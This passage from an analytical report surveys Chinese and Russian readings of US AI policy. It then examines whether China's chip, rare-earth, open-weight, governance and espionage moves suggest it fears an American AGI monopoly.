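Mei relies mostly on vocabulary and organisation charts, which a government can change without spending much. A national strategic project on the scale the article describes would also need money, and Congress has refused most of the funding the White House wanted for the Energy Department's AI office. Mei may still be right about the direction, since the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed more government power over the companies than any renaming could.

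### A slogan, a mobilisation or a waste of money

Other Chinese writers have been much less impressed by the same policies. Li (2025), in *America's Genesis Mission*, accepts that Genesis is a major effort to "solidify" American dominance in AI but calls the Manhattan Project label "little more than a political rallying point". Li Yan directs the institute for technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. That makes the article worth more attention than most commentary, though Li wrote it in English for a foreign audience.

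Li argues that the wartime project brought together people and money to solve a defined set of physics and engineering problems, while AI for science advances through constant changes in data, algorithms and computing power, with no single breakthrough to aim for. Its value comes from wide use. Li also doubts that Genesis will last, because Trump was cutting federal research money while launching it, American power grids are old, and laboratories, universities and companies will not readily share their data. The concern about research cuts was borne out in the fight over the 2027 budget.

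Li's article mistakenly says that Trump acknowledged in the order that American science lags behind China's, and a suspicious reader might make the same mistake. The order names no country, as Li notes elsewhere in the article.

A few weeks later, Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, they judged Genesis by its "policy intensity and organizational scale" and called it a nationwide mobilisation comparable to Apollo and the Manhattan Project. They wrote in January 2026, before the Energy Department had published its challenges or chosen the winning teams, so they were judging mostly what the order promised. Funding since then supports Li Yan's conclusion.

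Jiang Yuhao is more dismissive than either. In a Chinese policy journal, Jiang argued that a new name would not fix AI's economic problems, according to an English summary in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). American companies have spent enormous sums, Jiang says, but the productivity gains have mostly stayed inside the technology industry. Jiang also thinks AI can't learn factory workers' unwritten skills and is good mainly for tasks such as editing documents and summarising meetings. That badly underrates the models of late 2026, and Mei, writing nine days after the summary appeared, credits them with strong coding and scientific abilities.

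The monopolists in Jiang's account are technology companies, which control the compute, pay for academic research, and steer AI towards replacing and monitoring workers. Jiang proposes open-source models and public computing as the remedy. If Jiang is right, the United States is wasting a lot of money, and a rival would be sensible to let it continue.

In *从技术到权力*, a review of Chinese research on Trump's second-term AI strategy, Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026) found that some scholars stress the strategy's growing hostility, while others see mainly deregulation and a turn to the market. The second group reads the Action Plan much as David Sacks described it.

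### Chinese scholars who do see a race to AGI

A few Chinese researchers connect American policy directly to AGI. *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* (Li and Yang, 2025), an April paper by two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, examines Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners had announced at the White House that January. It describes Stargate as a way to combine government, companies and research institutes, speed up AGI, and so consolidate America's "技术霸主地位", its position as the technological hegemon. The paper was part of a project on national research planning commissioned by China's science ministry, so this reading could reach officials.

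Li and Yang treat Stargate as a national programme, although its money comes from private investors. Confusing company and state in this way makes a monopoly bid hard to recognise. But the challenges they see in it for China are a tighter technology blockade, fiercer competition in foreign markets and the loss of talented people. If they had expected AGI to cancel China's nuclear deterrent, they would surely have listed that first.

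Lu Chuanying of Tongji University gives the fullest account of an American AGI strategy in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), an essay collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Lu calls the American approach a "model-centred road" (模型中心道路), with AGI as its ultimate goal. Lu says the Action Plan and related orders are meant to secure breakthroughs in frontier models, while infrastructure and export controls maintain a "generational technology gap" (技术代差). Genesis then applies frontier models to energy, materials and biology.

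Lu was right that Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, had AGI in mind. The idea of a generation's gap also matches American chip policy well. But Lu makes the policy seem tidier than it was. He presents a January 2025 order on AI infrastructure as built around Stargate, but Biden issued that order, and the companies announced Stargate a week later, after Trump had taken office. Lu stresses how heavily Washington relies on a few companies. He treats the American and Chinese approaches as rational responses to different circumstances and thinks neither is simply better.

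Two other essays in the collection deal with the danger. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, writes that the story of "winning the AI race" has come to dominate American policy. The complaint is that if governments treat every advance as a victory for one side, they will find it politically impossible to cooperate on safety when they most need to, and each may mistake the other's technical failures for attacks.

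Qi Haotian of Peking University comes closest to sharing the fears of American theorists. He writes that AI could make it possible, and tempting, for a stronger state to find and destroy a weaker one's nuclear forces, and that the weaker state might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them. He does not attribute this risk to the Action Plan or Genesis. He also rejects the usual description of the rivalry as a security dilemma, and thinks it could be worse because neither the United States nor China is satisfied with the status quo and both want to use AI to change it in their favour. Because he says this of China too, he is probably not just repeating propaganda.

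### Russian statements

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added, in a less quoted passage, that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came first. Putin explained more plainly than Li Qiang did in Shanghai why sole possession would matter, but he named no country and was speaking seven years before the first of the American documents.

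His later complaint was narrower. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, he said that Western search engines and generative models ignored or cancelled Russian culture, and that a foreign monopoly on such systems in Russia was unacceptable and dangerous. He was worried about which models Russians would use and what they would learn from them. If American officials define winning as market share, Moscow would see Russians' reliance on foreign models as a loss.

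On July 16, 2026, Russia and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement of China's world AI organisation, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript for July 17. That suggests Moscow wants an alternative to American leadership, though it gave up very little by joining. Sputnik's use of "superintelligence" to explain the American term "SI" was a bad translation, not an accusation.

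### Where the readings agree and divide

The vocabulary differs a good deal between officials and scholars.

| Word | Who used it | What they applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly (垄断) | Li Qiang; the delegation to the OPCW | Unnamed countries and, for Li, companies |
| Monopoly | Jiang Yuhao | Technology companies |
| Hegemony (霸权) or hegemon (霸主) | Li and Yang; Mei, Zeng and Zhan | Stargate; American strategy on AI |
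| Dominance | Li Yan | Genesis |
| A generation's gap (技术代差) | Lu | The Action Plan and export controls |
| Coercion, or abuse of controls | The foreign and commerce ministries | American accusations and chip restrictions |

The second "hegemony" entry comes from *美欧人工智能监管合作、分歧及中国战略突围的“机会窗口”* (April 2025), whose lead author is also named Mei Yang. The paper describes the American goal as 护持技术霸权, preserving technological hegemony. The United States can only preserve what it already has, so "hegemony" here means a leading position it has held for decades while other countries, including China, built powerful technology of their own.

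Nearly all these writers agree that Washington wants to stay ahead and keep China behind, and that national security now shapes its AI policy. Lu and Cai (2025) say so in *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, but still see considerable room for cooperation on AI safety, technical standards and preventing the spread of intelligent weapons. The writers disagree about whether the American state can organise such a project and whether AGI is its purpose, though the officials among them have avoided the question about AGI.

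None of these Chinese or Russian official statements accuses the United States of seeking sole possession of AGI or superintelligence. Mao Ning came fairly close on June 5, 2026, when she said that AI "should not be owned by major countries", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript. But "major countries" is plural and China calls itself a major country, so the phrase does not single out the United States.

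Xi came closer a month later in his Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). DW quotes him as saying that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He almost certainly meant the United States. But he was worried about "historical injustices" and poorer countries' access to AI, and he proposed a "symphony" of cooperation instead. Chen, an analyst at the conference, made the accusation openly in the PBS report: "China will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology."

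Li Yan sees little reason to ask whether the United States is seeking a monopoly, because "no country can monopolize technology anymore". If Xi's advisers agree, they have less reason to sabotage an American project, even one that aims at a monopoly. They might also be slower to notice such a project.

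## What China has done in response

If Chinese leaders believed that Washington was trying to gain a strategic monopoly, they would probably do at least one of the following:

- start a crash programme of their own to build AGI or superintelligence;
- sabotage the American companies' work, as the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction predicts;
- demand urgent limits on the most advanced AI and offer something in return;
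- stop depending on American technology as fast as they could.

Making its own chips would be the weakest of these signs that China sees a US bid for monopoly, because China would want them even if it feared nothing worse than export controls. Sabotage would be much harder to explain any other way.

American controls on AI chips began in October 2022, two years before the commission's report. The Action Plan came in July 2025 and Genesis in November 2025. A Chinese policy adopted before one of these events can't have been a response to it, although later American moves may have led China to speed the policy up.

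### Plans, targets and money

China's main AI policy is still "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through the economy. It dates from March 2024, eight months before the commission's report, and the State Council (2025) turned it into detailed instructions in August 2025. The main targets are for the use of AI agents and "intelligent terminals" (devices with AI built in), whose penetration rate is supposed to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025).

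By December 2026, China's planning agency was reporting that AI had penetrated more than 80 percent of key industries. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) gives that figure without defining it, so a steelworks with one AI camera might count. The government has also set up more than 30 national bases where companies can try out AI. At one of them, in Jinan, an industrial internet company is testing AI in the software that factories use for design and production control.

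China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* identifies the plan as the first major national policy document to mention AGI explicitly. But the plan promises only to "explore" paths towards AGI, and gives no date or budget in that passage. Elsewhere it does set numerical targets, such as for core digital industries to reach 12.5 percent of GDP by 2030, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China's 15th Five-Year Plan Embeds AI Across Its Entire Economy*.

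Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on one index. Other readers thought the planners sounded confident. Neither description suggests that the government had just realised it might soon be helpless.

China's state funding is large, but most of it goes to industry in general. China set up its biggest recent chip fund, worth $47.5 billion, in May 2024. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $146 billion) of financing over five years for AI companies and their suppliers (cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). If the chip fund is also spread over five years, the two come to about $39 billion a year. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of US GDP, and the same share of China's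 GDP today would be roughly $80 billion.

Provincial subsidies, military budgets and the companies' own investment would raise the Chinese total, perhaps by a lot, but it would still be hard to match the American companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The Bank of China's announcement came two months after the commission's report, so it could in principle have been a reply, but a bank that finances a whole industry is poorly suited to a crash programme.

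### Whether China is racing to AGI

Specialists disagree about the purpose of this activity. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) likewise found that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority and were focused on development.

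The sceptics' best evidence is that China has not mobilised for AGI as it did under Mao for nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. The state concentrated scientists and scarce materials on that earlier effort, which Chinese politicians still invoke as "two bombs, one satellite". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer in the race and a sceptic, reported that Xi had praised this kind of mobilisation in general but had not started one for AGI. Companies were instead adding DeepSeek's model to everything from chat apps to air conditioners.

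The fullest case on the other side is Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, which follows the idea through eight years of documents:

- In 2017 the State Council's AI plan included research on "general" AI models.
- In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI was a strategic lever in global competition.
- In 2020 Beijing's city government and two ministries backed a new institute for general AI.
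- In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool compute and explore "new paths" towards AGI.
- In April 2025 Shanghai launched its own AGI programme, and Xi urged the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI.

Jamestown argues that spreading AI and building AGI are parts of one Chinese strategy, so evidence of the first doesn't count against the second. This weakens any argument that relies on AI Plus alone to show that China isn't pursuing AGI.

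The documents are less clear than Jamestown suggests. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks readers in 2017 could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI. That reading was no longer safe by 2026, because the Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose models. Jamestown also treats the AI Plus targets for agents and devices as AGI policy, but a government might set the same targets just to sell more robots and phones.

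Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She finds that many Chinese scientists want AGI but expect to reach it by a different route. American laboratories hope AI will soon write better AI in a fast software loop. The Chinese researchers she quotes are more likely to want a system that perceives the physical world, predicts what its actions will do, acts through a robot body and learns from the result. This loop is slower because it depends on physical machinery, but it suits a country with many factories and too few chips.

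If Xi's advisers share this view of intelligence, they have less reason to fear that an American company will suddenly gain a lead that China cannot close. They may well have heard it, because Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must act in the physical world, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session where Xi spoke of winning the advantage.

But some Chinese laboratories are already working on the fast loop without calling it that. Qian describes a state-backed institute in Shanghai whose system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. He also describes the company MiniMax, which said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. A 2026 article in The Wire China calls it a misconception that Chinese laboratories had neglected the frontier, citing two strong new models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2.

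China's strong models are evidence that its companies are competing hard, which the sceptics mostly accept, but not that the state is running a crash programme. The hardware suggests there isn't a large one. Chinese companies still train their best models mainly on foreign chips that they access through partners abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Few governments would run a secret national project in foreign data centres. The armed forces could be quietly collecting Huawei chips for such a project, but those chips are about two generations behind.

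Most of Jamestown's evidence dates from before November 2024, so it does little to show that China is reacting to American talk. If Jamestown is right about China's aims, Beijing wanted AGI long before any of the three American documents, and for its own reasons. The explicit AGI clause of March 2026 came after those documents, but also after DeepSeek's R1 had shown that a Chinese company could get close to the frontier.

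American talk could still influence China later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing. Dean Ball has a similar worry. In remarks that Qian quotes, he was thankful that China's government did not seem convinced about AGI, and said that a country convinced late has to pay more to catch up.

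### Turning down American chips

China has quickly reduced its dependence on American chips. *The Inversion*, from the newsletter China AI Dispatch, reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from roughly 95 percent at its peak to about 55 percent in 2025, while Chinese suppliers' share rose to 41 percent. When Washington cleared the H20 for sale again in July 2025, Beijing opened a security investigation into the chip, which amounted to an import ban. Beijing also kept out the H200. In April 2026, DeepSeek announced that it was moving to Huawei's chips.

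American language may have played some part here. After Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick talked of getting Chinese developers "addicted", any government might have told its companies not to buy. But he was talking about dependence, which a government could resent without having any theory of superintelligence.

Chip controls better explain the speed of China's response. After Washington's reversals over the H20, a Chinese company that depended on Nvidia chips could expect to lose its supply at any time. The Action Plan's proposal to check where chips are located would also worry a Chinese security agency.

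China's general direction predates both. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) dates "Made in China 2025", the plan to turn the country into an advanced manufacturing power, to May 2015 and the national AI plan to July 2017. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), specialists discuss the first five-year plan since the chip controls, but DigiChina's introduction traces official high-technology ambitions back decades.

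Beijing's refusal of the H200 is hard to reconcile with fear of a monopoly bid. One Chinese practitioner described Huawei's chips to the Asia Society as "less than H100", and the H200 is better than the H100. If Beijing expected the first country to reach AGI to dominate everyone else, it would surely buy every H200 it could get while building up its own industry. It chose instead to protect Huawei's market, which makes sense if it expects the competition to last for decades.

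Beijing could do this partly because Chinese companies were renting better chips abroad. If it starts buying H200s in bulk now that Washington has restricted such rentals, it may be more worried about falling behind than its policy so far suggests.

### Rare earths and other minerals

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and electronics. It has used this position, and a similar one in some chipmaking metals, to pressure the United States.

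| American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2024: Biden restricts sales to 140 more companies, mostly Chinese chip firms | December 3: a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2, 2025: Trump announces very high tariffs | April 4: licences required for seven rare earths |
| September 29, 2025: Washington extends its blacklist to companies' subsidiaries | October 9: controls on five more rare earths, and on foreign products that contain Chinese ones |
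| Late October 2025: Trump and Xi agree a trade truce | November: the October controls and the metals ban are suspended for a year |

China imposed none of its restrictions soon after the Action Plan or Genesis. The metals ban came two weeks after the commission's report, but only a day after the US chip restrictions. When Trump launched Genesis in November 2025, Beijing had just suspended its toughest controls, and it left them suspended.

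Of China's responses, the October 2025 export rules came closest to a measure against American AI. They called for case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. A country trying to stop a monopoly bid would have good reason to keep such rules, but China gave them up within weeks in return for a trade deal. This suggests they were mainly for bargaining.

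On November 9, 2026, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the April 2025 licence requirements were never lifted. They cover dysprosium and terbium, which are used in missile magnets. China has suspended its ban on gallium and the other metals until January 27, 2027, but still forbids sales of dual-use goods to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

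### Open-weight models, and the first limits on them

Chinese laboratories give away the weights of many of their best models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks they aim to make Chinese systems the world's default and take away American companies' power to charge high prices. Her essay appears in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS. She sees a weakness in the strategy, because a laboratory that gives away its model can't charge much for it either and may not earn enough to keep competing.

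Open weights would also be a sensible defence against an American monopoly if the open models stay close to the frontier, because nobody can be the sole owner of a capability that anyone can download. But Alibaba and DeepSeek were already releasing weights in 2023, before the American documents, and a company short of chips has a commercial reason to let customers run its models on their own hardware.

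In 2026 Beijing began moving to limit foreign access to Chinese AI. Officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The newspaper's sources said that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had added to officials' concern. On October 16 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but exempts online access to models that a Chinese company runs itself.

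This looks more like a reaction to the United States than AI Plus does, and one American model's capabilities seem to have prompted it. Beijing responded by protecting its own technology, much as Washington does. That response also undercuts the idea that China sees open weights as its protection against a monopoly, because a country that relied on them for that purpose would want its best models spread as widely as possible. In July, before the October proposal, leaders of Chinese laboratories told the Asia Society that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models.

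### Proposals for world governance

On July 26, 2025, three days after the White House released its Action Plan, China published a *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Officials are unlikely to have written and cleared an international plan in three days, so it probably wasn't a reply to the American one. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards body ANSI, describes it as building on the initiative that Xi launched in October 2023. ANSI lists the plan's priorities as infrastructure, uses of AI in particular sectors, data, openness, sustainability and help for poorer countries, none of which would restrain a national AGI project.

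Xi launched the 2023 initiative the day after Washington tightened its chip controls, so the controls may have influenced it. But he chose a long-planned summit for the launch, so the controls can't be the whole explanation.

The organisation that Li Qiang proposed on the day the 2025 plan came out is now called the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. The United States did not sign. By November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and in early November China was still preparing the organisation for full operation.

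Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. WAICO is supposed to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, coordinate rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source work. Any state can apply to join, and members can leave with a year's notice. If members can't reach consensus, they decide by a two-thirds vote, so China has no formal veto.

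China's offer is modest. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reported that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or about a thousand a year for all of them. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks WAICO mostly brings together things China was already doing with individual countries. It may still help China win customers and United Nations votes.

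WAICO would be nearly useless as a defence against an American monopoly, because its agreement limits it to civilian AI and the United States is not a member. A government that feared sole American possession of superintelligence would take its demands to Washington. In the talks between the two countries, however, it was the American side that proposed incident warnings and pre-release checks.

### Sabotage, spying and copying

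There appears to be no public evidence that China has sabotaged an American AI project. That is limited reassurance, because a skilled saboteur would make a training run fail in a way that looked like an ordinary bug, and a company that discovered the sabotage might not want to tell its investors.

China has prepared for another kind of sabotage, against American infrastructure. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-backed hackers, had broken into energy, water and transport networks and was positioning itself to disrupt them in a crisis. An attack on the power grid could also shut down data centres. But the hackers had been active for years before the commission wrote about AGI, and the agencies linked their activity to a possible military conflict, not to AI.

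Spying is much better documented than sabotage. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing designs for the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese firms. He had allegedly started copying files in 2022. Spying can reveal where a project is vulnerable to sabotage, but stolen designs also help anyone who wants to build the same thing.

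A company can distill a rival's model by collecting its answers, without breaking into the rival's systems. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) discussed DeepSeek's copying of American models and predicted that the company's next model would probably use the same methods. Beijing rejects such accusations. If they are true, Chinese companies have a strong interest in the American laboratories' continued success, because they can't distill a model that someone has disabled.
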